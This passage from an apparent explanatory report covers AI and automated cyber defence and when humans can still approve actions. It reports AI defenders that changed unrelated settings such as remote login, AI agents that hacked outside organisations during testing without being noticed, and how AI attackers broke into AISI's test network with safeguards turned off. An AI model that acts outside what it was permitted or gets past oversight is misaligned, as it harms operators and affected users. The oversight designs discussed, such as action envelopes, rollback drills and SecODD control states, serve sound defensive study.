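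The defenders probably caused much of the lost service themselves. Balassone and colleagues report that the agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and that people sometimes had to redirect them. A defender that breaks remote login on a real server may lock out the engineers needed to repair it.

The study has other limits. Fifteen minutes is short for a multi-stage attack, and only one attacker gained full control of a machine. Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither side achieved anything. The agents were not fully autonomous, since people stepped in on the attacking side too. Several members of the team work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the models of late 2026, and better models could change the result in either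 direction. Hack The Box has since closed this type of game, so nobody can repeat the study exactly. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten similar contests, which also award points for keeping services running.

### A network with nobody watching

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that attackers had performed much better on its test network, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way into a well-designed network with no deliberate openings.

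OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model first completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

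In the set-up that Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models began on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no account there. They had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator of the research division's Windows systems. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, administrators had a separate workstation, and software protected individual computers. The models formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

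A mistake by AISI made the task easier than planned. The models were supposed to break into outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them skip that stage by sending traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work.

More important for judging defence, the network had no SOC, and no person or AI system responded to what the models did. A run counted as a success if the model obtained the password, however many alerts it might have set off. In a staffed network, a failed experiment in the second hour could lead an analyst to block the attacker's computer, forcing the attacker to start again from elsewhere. An attacker who expects this has to work more quietly, which usually means more slowly. Zero Energy measures what an attacker can do against fixed protections, so it cannot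 show whether the attacker would beat defenders who respond.

The result is still relevant because many real networks are unattended for long periods. A team that goes home at 5 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m. leaves its network alone for 16 hours, and more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have finished in that time. The slower GPT-6 Astra would typically have needed a weekend. In this one respect, the test is fairly realistic for an organisation with no night cover.

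The result also weakens Hutchins's argument that good prevention can stop fast attacks without AI. It doesn't refute it, because he recommends hiding stored passwords from intruders, and AISI had to switch off Credential Guard, the Windows feature that does this, because the technology it depends on did not work well in the simulation. Zorz notes that Zero Energy also differed from a typical company in being small, running entirely on its own servers, and having no real users or forgotten old systems. Some of these differences make a real network harder to attack, and others make it easier.

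### Attackers that meet resistance

These results don't show how well a capable AI attacker performs against defences that respond, which *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) still described as a critical gap in the research. In the paper's own experiment, AI agents tried to move through a simulated Windows network to a protected file. The first step in one scenario was to switch off a computer's antivirus and monitoring, which would have been a good reason for an alert in a staffed network. Nobody was there to act on it in the experiment, yet the agents still failed often, usually because they entered commands incorrectly or lost track of passwords.

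*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that an AI defender protected two robots, a humanoid and a lawn mower, against attacks that took complete control of them when they were undefended. The paper also cites an experiment in which an AI defender running on an organisation's own computers contained an attacker that used a frontier model. These results are encouraging, but they come from Alias Robotics, which sells this kind of defence. An undefended robot is also a weak baseline, since a simple rule that blocks all unexpected connections might have stopped the same attacks. Such a rule would also inconvenience far fewer legitimate users on a robot lawn mower than on a company network.

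AISI's network would be a good place for a fairer test. The same models could attack it while an AI defender, a human team or both tried to stop them, with simulated staff using the network as in the fourth CAGE challenge. Some runs should have no attacker, to measure how often the defender disrupts normal work. Even a defender that stopped GPT-6.2 Astra every time would be hard to keep switched on if it also disconnected the research division twice a week when nothing was wrong.

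## Automated defence in live networks: case reports of successes and failures

In a live network, defensive software that acts on the wrong computer stops someone's work, and sometimes a whole organisation's. Documented cases go back to at least 2003, long before AI agents.

### A worm sent to remove a worm

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Somebody then released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw and removed Blaster. IT World Canada described how Welchia also downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer to install it, and searched aggressively for more machines to infect. On a single home computer this was a reasonable repair, although the owner had not asked for it. In a large organisation, many computers did this at once, and Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported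 that the traffic brought down corporate networks.

Welchia reached the US Navy's internal network at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August. Symantec, which made the Navy's antivirus software, released a signature for detecting the worm late that day, and the contractor running the network began installing it within minutes. By then Welchia had infected thousands of computers. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), web services on 50,000 PCs slowed almost to a standstill, and containing the worm took until Wednesday morning. The contractor described milder effects, mainly intermittent delays to email and shared drives. Antivirus software had already kept Blaster, the worm Welchia was designed to remove, out of the network.

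The Navy had been about to install the same patch itself, but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused trouble. This human check left the flaw open, and an officer responsible for the network said afterwards that he wished the patch had gone out two days sooner. But the Navy's staff knew that they had stopped Blaster, and they could have installed the patch on a few hundred computers at a time.

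A month later Welchia got into the US State Department's system for screening visa applicants. The department cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it cleaned the network, according to InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*. The system was down for more than nine hours over two days, OODA Loop (2003) reported. During the shutdown the United States could not issue visas anywhere, and ESJ (2003) noted that no backup was ready. Welchia did not damage the screening system, so the quarantine, which people had ordered, probably caused part of the stoppage.

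Weaver (2003), a researcher at Berkeley, told a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should put an end to the idea of "defensive worms". Commercial defensive software avoids one of Welchia's faults because the network's owner chooses to install it and can limit what it does.

### Containment in 128 seconds

One of the better-documented products is automatic attack disruption, part of Microsoft's Defender security software. According to Microsoft's documentation, it combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and acts if its confidence is high enough. It can disable an account, or make protected computers refuse connections from a suspicious account or machine. A newer version, still on trial according to the documentation, can also isolate a computer from nearly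 everything except the security service. Isolation expires after a set time, and staff can undo any of these actions. They can also exempt particular accounts or machines in advance, although Microsoft advises against it.

Microsoft says it keeps confidence, its term for precision, at 99% or higher, so at least 99 of every 100 containment recommendations from a detector should involve a real attack. This standard is demanding when real attacks are rare. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, where about one alert in 10,000 was real, software that caught every attack would reach 99% only if it acted on no more than about one harmless alert in a million. Requiring several signals to agree makes such precision more plausible, but it also leaves doubtful cases to people.

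Only Microsoft reports this precision figure, and Microsoft also decides which containments were correct. The documentation gives neither the number of containments nor the share of attacks that the software misses. At 99% precision, 100,000 containments a year would include 1,000 mistaken ones, and the effect of each would depend on whether it affected a spare laptop or a hospital server.

Microsoft has published a timed log of one success, at the direct-selling company QNET. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. After two detectors reacted simultaneously, the defence software took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the computer, 14 to start and 12 to finish. The computer was therefore off the network 128 seconds after detection, without an analyst's involvement. QNET has a small security operations centre and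 relies on the software for the first five minutes of a serious incident.

The 128 seconds is far shorter than the average criminal breakout time, though longer than the fastest. It excludes anything that happened before the first detection. According to the log, the file was opened between 8:30 and 9:22, but the time is about 9:23 in another part of Microsoft's account.

Microsoft argues that waiting for a person to approve the isolation could have given the attacker time to steal passwords and secure a way back in. That is possible, but Microsoft saw no attempt to reach another machine before or after the isolation, so an analyst who approved it after ten minutes might have had the same result. Nobody can tell from this one case, because the isolation cut the attack short.

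The argument for letting software act without approval is stronger at night. The first sign of an attack on a medical research lab came at about 4 a.m. on a Friday in August 2023. Microsoft reports that its software contained the compromised account before the attackers did any harm. If the lab had no one on shift, an approval request would have waited until staff arrived.

Containing one account is often not enough. Microsoft (2025) describes an attack on a manufacturer by criminals using Akira ransomware. The software contained the first account they used, but they then obtained an administrator's password, possibly from a part of the network the software did not cover. In another case, published in March, Microsoft (2026) reports that containment blocked thousands of attempts to log in or gain access and slowed the attackers considerably. But the attackers still held other privileged accounts.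 On the fifth day, they used these to send out a setting that disabled Defender's protections, then tried to spread ransomware the same way. Microsoft credits a second automatic feature with stopping the ransomware.

Five days is long enough for people to contribute a great deal. In that case, automatic containment gave defenders more time, but they still had to find the other accounts the attackers held, and an analyst could have worked on that at human speed.

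### Locked out on a Saturday

On Saturday 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft had locked legitimate users out of their accounts. Microsoft had just switched on a new program in Entra ID, its login service, meant to act on leaked passwords. In Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), one administrator reports that the program appeared in his organisation's system just after 5 a.m. and immediately began flagging accounts.

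Some of the blocked Microsoft Entra accounts had unique passwords, which made a leak unlikely, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Microsoft admitted generating the alerts by mistake. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes them to an error in how Microsoft logged tokens, the digital passes that keep users signed in.

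The software did mistake legitimate users for threats, but having a person approve each lockout might not have prevented this. A reviewer looking at a single flagged account would have had little reason to doubt the warning. A burst of lockouts at unrelated organisations just after a new program went live was a better clue, and Microsoft was in the best position to see it. Limiting how many accounts the program could lock before a person checked would have kept the damage small, but it would also have slowed the response to a real mass leak.

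Correct containment can also cause trouble if analysts do not know that software did it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts an incident from the spring of 2025, in which an employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The organisation's analysts did not realise these changes were automatic, mistook them for signs of an intruder spreading through the network, and called in the security leadership.

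Microsoft's current documentation describes a yellow banner and a tag that mark automatic actions. With such labels, the analysts could have answered their question in seconds if they were looking at the right screen. In this case people needed to know about the action, though they didn't need to approve it.

### Turning a defender against its owner

An intruder can exploit automatic containment. Enriquez (2026) describes the method in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a student paper for SANS Institute. The intruder uses several accounts in ways that look like a serious attack, until the defensive software classifies them as compromised with high confidence and disables them. If these include administrators' accounts, the people who should be stopping the intruder can no longer log in.

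Enriquez tried this against Microsoft's attack disruption on a test network with 18 accounts. The software disabled all 18, including the administrator account for the whole network, and left the network inaccessible. High precision does not prevent this, because flagging an account that an intruder is using counts as a correct detection even if the intruder wants the account disabled.

The test network was tiny, and an intruder who controlled that many accounts could do a lot of damage without the defender's help. Locking out a company of 10,000 people this way would be much harder, but an intruder who only wants to delay the response needs to lock out just the administrators. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, gave CSO Online the same warning about systems that organisations leave unconfigured.

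Microsoft did not comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers should leave attack disruption on and exempt selected accounts where their operations require it. Exempting every administrator would be a mistake, because ransomware attackers want those accounts most, as the attack on the manufacturer showed. A better compromise is to exempt one or two accounts used only in emergencies and set an alert for any login to them.

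Without such an account, the ability to undo an action may be of little use, because somebody has to be able to log in to use it. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose that software should act alone only within declared limits and with a rehearsed rollback. The US Army wants an undo function in its defensive agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*.

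### The CrowdStrike update

The largest failure occurred on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. The software had not mistaken legitimate activity for an attack. Kang and colleagues likewise treat the outage as an example of security software disrupting services, not as a mistaken containment.

CrowdStrike's sensor, the program that watches each computer, receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor go out in stages, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, consists of data files that describe behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike released these without the same staging so that the sensor could keep up with new attack techniques.

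CrowdStrike's sensor expected 20 input fields, but the faulty file supplied 21, according to the company's *Executive Summary* (2024). The mismatch made the sensor read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a checking program should have rejected the file but had a bug. CrowdStrike had trusted that program partly because four earlier releases of the same type had caused no problems.

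CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached about 8.5 million Windows devices. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives that estimate and puts it at less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run essential services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

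Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The others had crashed, and many crashed again on restarting, before they could download a correction. According to GeekWire, the fix was to start each computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that administrators had to do this by hand unless they could automate it. Fixing 8.5 million computers at ten minutes each would take 1.4 million hours. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

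A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them. Testing the file on even one ordinary computer would probably have revealed the fault, since the file caused a crash when the sensor loaded it. The delay would have done little harm, because the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

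One person could have stopped the update by checking whether the first few thousand computers stayed online, without approving it separately for each of the 8.5 million machines. The same precaution would suit an AI defender, because its maker also has to update it often and on many networks at once.

### Patching in a hurry

A series of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether organisations were now patching too fast. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the following outages, among others.

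| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools, worldwide | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US, for over four hours | Network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions, delayed | Software bug |
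| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | Internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The NSA outage has the clearest link to AI. In October, a warning about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had led to urgent patching. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did "not come back up" as expected after the patching. His explanation is compatible with the NSA's, since organisations often install patches during planned maintenance, but the two give different impressions of how rushed the work was.

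The evidence for the banks is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages were due to rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. The report relies on three unnamed sources. Microsoft's outage fits this explanation poorly, because the company had been installing the defective fix since the summer. Microsoft also said that neither AI nor agents had caused the outage.

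But organisations do face real pressure to patch. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one breakage in a month would be 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400. These percentages only illustrate how the risk grows, because real fixes don't fail independently and no organisation uses every Microsoft product. Former security officials have similarly warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to more downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

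Nothing in these reports suggests that a machine defender acted without approval. AI had sped up the search for flaws, but organisations still needed time to test the fixes. They had to choose between installing a barely tested patch and leaving a known flaw open. The Navy left a flaw open in 2003, and the Welchia worm got in. If Clayton is right, the NSA did something closer to rushing out a patch, and temporarily lost a network. Patching a few machines first makes quick installation safer and usually delays it by hours rather than weeks.

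### The cases nobody published

Microsoft, which sells the software, published all the reports of successful containment described here. The big failures became public because they were too large to hide. If software wrongly isolates one laptop for an hour, someone calls the help desk and nobody outside the company hears of it. Many successes also stay private, because few organisations like to announce that an intruder got in.

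Some incidents also go unpublished because the victim never notices them. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations during testing, and two of those organisations had not detected the intrusions (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

These cases therefore don't show how often automated defence succeeds or fails. Microsoft's four success stories could be typical results for its software or the best four out of many thousands. The cases also provide little evidence about AI agents with broad authority over a network, because the software in them chose from a short list of actions. Kang and colleagues note that fully unattended defence is not yet ordinary practice, so such agents have had few chances to succeed or fail.

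Some of the missing evidence probably exists, because Defender logs its automatic actions. Microsoft could publish the number of containments and the share that customers reversed as mistaken, with separate figures for laptops, servers and administrators' accounts. A customer's SOC can already review its own log of automatic isolations and work out how many were triggered by harmless activity, how long each lasted and whose work it stopped.

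## When a person can still decide in time: calculations and oversight designs

A person can approve a defensive action in time only if the whole response takes less time than the attacker needs to do serious harm. The response time is the sum of how long software takes to detect the intrusion, how long the alert waits for someone to be free, how long that person takes to review it, and how long the containment takes to work.

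The security writer Winn Schwartau gave a shorter version of this timing condition in Times Higher Education in 2000. He wrote that a network is secure if its protection lasts longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. The reaction can be divided into waiting, review and execution. A machine defender would remove the waiting and the review, but it would still have to detect the attack first.

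### Six minutes too late

Suppose detection takes 5 minutes, the alert waits 20 minutes in a queue, and an analyst reviews it for 10 minutes. Containment then starts 35 minutes after the intruder got in. CrowdStrike put the mean breakout time for criminals in 2025 at 29 minutes, so an intruder moving at that speed would have reached a second machine six minutes before containment started.

The mean breakout time doesn't show how many intruders are slower than average. For illustration, the table assumes a mean of 29 minutes and that an intruder who has not yet broken out is equally likely to do so in any minute. It leaves out execution time, which was 26 seconds in Microsoft's QNET case.

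| Arrangement | Time from first access to containment | Intruders contained before breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert waits 20 minutes, analyst reviews it for 10 | 35 minutes | 30% |
| Analyst is free at once and reviews it for 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 60% |
| Software acts unless an analyst cancels within 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 79% |
| Software acts at once | 5 minutes | 84% |

On these assumptions, having an analyst free at once raises the share of intruders stopped before they break out by 30 percentage points, and removing the analyst raises it by another 24. Giving the analyst two minutes to cancel the response lowers the share by only about 5 points. The remaining 16% of intruders break out before anything detects them, so a faster response would not stop them.

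Breakout also comes before serious harm. In the case Mandiant described that began with a fake browser update, the intruders did nothing by hand for about 70 minutes, so a 35-minute response would have been early enough. CSET and the Turing Institute add that copying large files takes time and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. They conclude that some defensive tasks can still be done at human speed.

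### What a minute costs

Fast worms are the opposite case. At Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a one-minute delay meant about seven doublings, or roughly 130 times as many infected computers. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives the doubling time a margin of error of one second either way, so the factor could be from 80 to 260. These figures apply only early in the spread, because after about three minutes the worm's traffic had clogged the networks it was using and growth slowed.

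People responded quickly, and within an hour many sites were blocking the network port that Slammer used, but the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before then. The blocking relieved congestion but did not limit the spread. The decision to block the port was unusually easy because few essential services needed it. If Slammer had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm, and software that blocked it within seconds would have done that damage sooner.

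How long people have to decide also depends on which response they choose. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated defences against Code Red, a worm from 2001 that doubled about every 37 minutes. Defenders who blocked the address of each infected computer had to react within 20 minutes to keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over a day. Defenders who filtered out traffic containing the worm's code had two hours, because one filter stops every copy. That is enough time for a person to approve the filter. Against a worm that searched for victims 100 times as fast, however, even the filter had to be in place within about two minutes.

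All these times assume that every machine on the internet takes part. When only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, no reaction time was short enough to keep a worm ten times as fast as Code Red from infecting 18% of vulnerable machines. It spread through the few routes that nobody was filtering. A company has a similar problem if some of its computers don't run its defensive software, and making that software faster won't solve it.

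### Sixteen seats

The 20-minute wait in the first example depends on staffing. Vectra AI's 2023 survey found that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day. At five minutes each, these would take about 374 hours of work a day, or about 15.6 seats staffed around the clock. At 4.2 people per seat, that requires about 65 analysts, before allowing for illness or holidays. ENISA's more realistic figure of six people per seat raises the total to about 93.

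A team of ten, the most common size in Crowley's 2025 survey, would have 46 seconds per alert if all ten did nothing else. The 4,484 figure is too rough an estimate to justify hiring 65 people. Even so, a typical SOC cannot keep a promise to have a person review every alert.

Even 16 seats would leave almost no spare capacity. If alerts arrive at random and reviews vary in length but average about five minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about ten minutes. Adding two seats, which would take roughly eight more people, would cut the wait to about one minute. Real alerts come in bursts, especially during an attack, so real waits would be longer, and a SOC that hires for its average workload will be slowest during an attack.

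### Ten innocent machines for each compromised one

Software could skip the queue by isolating a computer after every alarm. Whether that is sensible depends mostly on how rare attacks are.

Suppose a detector screens a million events, 100 of them hostile. If it catches 99% of the hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 99 hostile events and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its alarms (99 of 1,099) would be real. If each alarm concerns a different computer, automatic isolation would disconnect about ten uncompromised computers for each compromised one.

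Catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only slightly, to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 50%. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate here because almost all network activity is harmless.

People tend to focus on a detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector missed nothing, it could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that the site's one security officer would already have stopped paying attention to them.

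Axelsson's figure of two intrusions a day was a guess, but later measurements show a similar imbalance between attacks and harmless activity. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack, even after filtering by detection software. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* still lists the rarity of attacks among the main causes of alert fatigue.

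Requiring two detectors to flag the same event can make alarms more reliable. If both have the accuracy in the example and their mistakes are unrelated, they jointly flag 98 attacks and about one harmless event, so 99% of their joint alarms are real. But both may flag a nightly backup as data theft. If the second detector repeats just a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 100 machines are still disconnected by mistake, and only about half of the joint alarms are real.

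AI systems may well make such shared mistakes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that two models from different companies may have learned from much the same public data, so buying from two vendors does not guarantee independent judgements. He cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. He recommends measuring how much the models' errors overlap on cases with known answers, and preferring a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule, where one exists.

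### Quarantine with a time limit

Another way is to make false alarms less harmful. Under the rule that Chowdhury and Tanvir use for escalating alerts, if a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, acting and not acting carry about the same expected harm when the chance of an attack is 9%. If isolating a laptop for ten minutes does very little harm, it may be worth acting on alerts from even a poor detector.

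*Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) presents a defence based on this idea. The software quarantines a computer as soon as it behaves suspiciously, if possible by blocking only the suspicious kind of traffic. It releases the computer after a fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it, and can quarantine it again if the behaviour returns.

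Suppose the software takes an average of 5 minutes to catch an infected computer, raises a false alarm on each healthy one every 10 hours, and quarantines a computer for 10 minutes each time. In the model, infected computers then spend two thirds of the time in quarantine and healthy ones less than 2%. A worm would spread at about a third of its normal speed. Code Red's doubling time would rise from 37 minutes to almost two hours, which would give people time to find a permanent fix.

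Zou and colleagues tested the method with equations and simulations, not on a working network. It works better against worms than against human intruders, who can wait out a ten-minute quarantine. In the 35-minute example, the software would quarantine the computer at minute 5 and release it at minute 15, twenty minutes before the analyst finished. The quarantine has to last at least as long as the wait and the review combined, which here means 30 minutes. With 1,000 false alarms a day, uninfected computers would then spend a total of 500 hours a day in quarantine instead of 167. An organisation with slow analysts therefore needs longer quarantines and loses more work to false alarms.

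### Deciding before the attack

A time limit is one decision that people can make before an attack rather than during it. Ghanem extends this idea to an "action envelope", a set of actions that the software may take immediately, with people auditing a sample afterwards. The software must wait for approval before taking any other action, and if there is no time to wait, it must not take that action. Whether an action belongs in the envelope depends mainly on whether the organisation can undo it soon enough.

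Ghanem also asks how much harm a mistake would do, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the software's inputs. His rules lead to quite different results for different actions.

| Action | Most autonomy allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts and remove duplicates | Software acts alone | People check whether the ranking drifts |
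| Block a suspicious address | Software acts, a person can stop it | The block expires automatically |
| Isolate a production computer | Software acts, a person can stop it | Tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves first |
| Interpret odd behaviour in a control system | Software advises, a person decides | Applies where an attacker may have influenced what looks normal |
| Change the envelope | People only | The person responsible for the system decides |

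CSET and the Turing Institute likewise base the degree of autonomy on the impact of errors. They note that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval, so an envelope of permitted actions for software is not entirely new.

People can still override, roll back and audit the system's actions inside an envelope. An override requires someone who is awake, has the authority and notices in time. When an action is too fast for that, a rollback can still limit how long the mistake lasts. An audit comes too late for the people whose work the mistake stopped, but it can show that the envelope was too wide and help prevent the same mistake from happening again.

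In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, auditing a sample of automatic actions will catch more errors than having people approve every action. He states what result would prove him wrong, but the paper reports no experiment. The prediction is plausible, given how often analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted a wrong verdict, but nobody has tested it in a SOC.

### Rules from self-driving cars

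Makers of self-driving cars specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. SecODD, by Kang and colleagues, adapts this idea and is the most detailed of the envelope designs. An organisation lists which assets the software may act on, at what times, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which actions are allowed. During normal operation, a company might let the software isolate test computers but not touch customer-facing services, and forbid it from ever cancelling everyone's login at once. If there is strong evidence of ransomware, the permission to isolate computers can temporarily extend to production machines.

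The software is always in one of four control states:

- **Advisory:** it proposes an action and a person approves it.
- **Reversible automated:** it acts alone, but only where staff can undo the action within a set time.
- **High-impact automated:** it takes serious actions that people have authorised in advance, and a person must review each one afterwards.
- **Halt:** it stops acting and keeps only minimal authority.

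SecODD also requires an organisation to estimate the probability that a qualified person can override an action within a set time, given the control state and the moment. The organisation bases this estimate on records of how fast staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was working and who was on call.

Suppose staff have two minutes to stop a harmless test action, and they succeed in 45 of 50 drills by day (90%) but 10 of 50 at night (20%). On paper a person is on the loop at all hours, but at night the software is usually unsupervised. Few organisations probably know their own figures. Automation is also most valuable at night, when staff are least likely to correct it. A sensible compromise is to allow only easily reversible actions at night.

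The measure shows whether somebody could intervene in time, but not whether that person would recognise a mistake. An analyst who stops a test action because the drill instructions say so has shown speed but not judgement. Drills that mix correct and mistaken actions, without telling analysts which is which, would test both.

Staff must rehearse rollback to check that it works in practice. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority to act until they fix the problem. An operator must be able to halt the software through at least two independent channels. The software must not be able to rewrite its own logs.

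Kang and colleagues give an example in which the software mistakes an approved file transfer by staff for ransomware, because the server is renaming large numbers of files. The software disconnects the server, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that the server's programs depend on. The isolation disrupts a service that customers use.

The action in this case fails the audit because nobody had told the software about the transfer and the declared conditions did not cover it, although the logs were complete, a person could have overridden the action in time and the rollback worked. The audit assigns most of the responsibility to the organisation running the software. It recommends returning the software to the advisory state whenever it lacks current information about planned changes, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and withdrawing the software's authority after repeated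 false alarms on the same kind of system.

The example also shows that an organisation can do well on this kind of audit while its software causes trouble, since three of the four checks passed and customers still lost the service. The first remedy also has a weakness if missing information about planned changes puts the software in the advisory state, because the software would then have to wait for approval before acting against an intruder who can disrupt that information or who attacks during maintenance.

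In a second example, a clock error after maintenance makes employees' one-time login codes fail. The software misclassifies the failures as an attack and cancels logins across the organisation. Kang and colleagues would not let the software take this action on its own and would require two people to approve it. The software could still slow down login attempts or ask users for further proof of identity, which would hinder a real attacker without locking everyone out.

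Both examples are invented, and the pass and fail marks come from applying SecODD's rules to them. Kang and colleagues say they have not measured the method in a working SOC, so it is unknown whether SecODD reduces mistaken isolations or how much staff time the logs, drills and rehearsals would take.

### When the watch is busy

Envelopes and approval rules usually treat the reviewer as equally capable at all times. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the amount of human review to how busy the reviewer is. Its example is a fire control technician on a submarine, who handles the weapons and combat systems. In the paper's concept, the technician also watches a security display for nearly a thousand connected devices. Some alerts on the display come from the way the system was installed and never clear, so the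 technician learns to ignore it.

The submarine's own instruments already show how demanding the watch is, so the technician wears no sensors. Conklin and colleagues suggest rating the workload high if, for example, the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has manoeuvred three times in the past hour. The workload always counts as high when there is a torpedo in the water.

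A separate rating covers exposure to attack, which depends mainly on whether the submarine is communicating with the outside. During a torpedo evasion with no outside connection, workload is high and exposure is low, so the software holds back minor alerts. During a routine communications session, workload is low and exposure is high, so the software shows more alerts.

Depending on an alert's risk and the technician's capacity, the software can handle the alert itself and log it, prompt the technician to check the riskiest step in its reasoning, request a full review, or pass the case to specialists on shore. The last option is unavailable when the submarine cannot communicate. Instead of periscope depth, an ordinary SOC could use the number of open cases, the hours since the shift began and the number of analysts on duty.

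Showing people fewer alerts when they are busy is dangerous because an attacker may choose that moment, or create it. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from the workload rating because an adversary might influence them. Yet they also list the volume of alerts among the inputs that lower the technician's estimated capacity, so an intruder who sets off hundreds of minor alerts might cause the software to hide more of them. High exposure is supposed to counteract this by making the software show more alerts, but whether it would show enough depends on thresholds that nobody has calibrated.

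Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that the submarine's instruments can predict how well a person reviews alerts, as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it fairly easily by planting known attacks among the alerts on quiet and busy watches in a simulator and comparing how many the technicians catch.

### Actions nobody can undo

All of these designs depend on being able to undo an action, but some actions are permanent. Wiping a computer destroys any files that weren't backed up, along with evidence of how the intruder got in. Even a reversible action can have permanent effects. If software disconnects a hospital's medication server for ten minutes, a patient may miss a dose before the server is reconnected.

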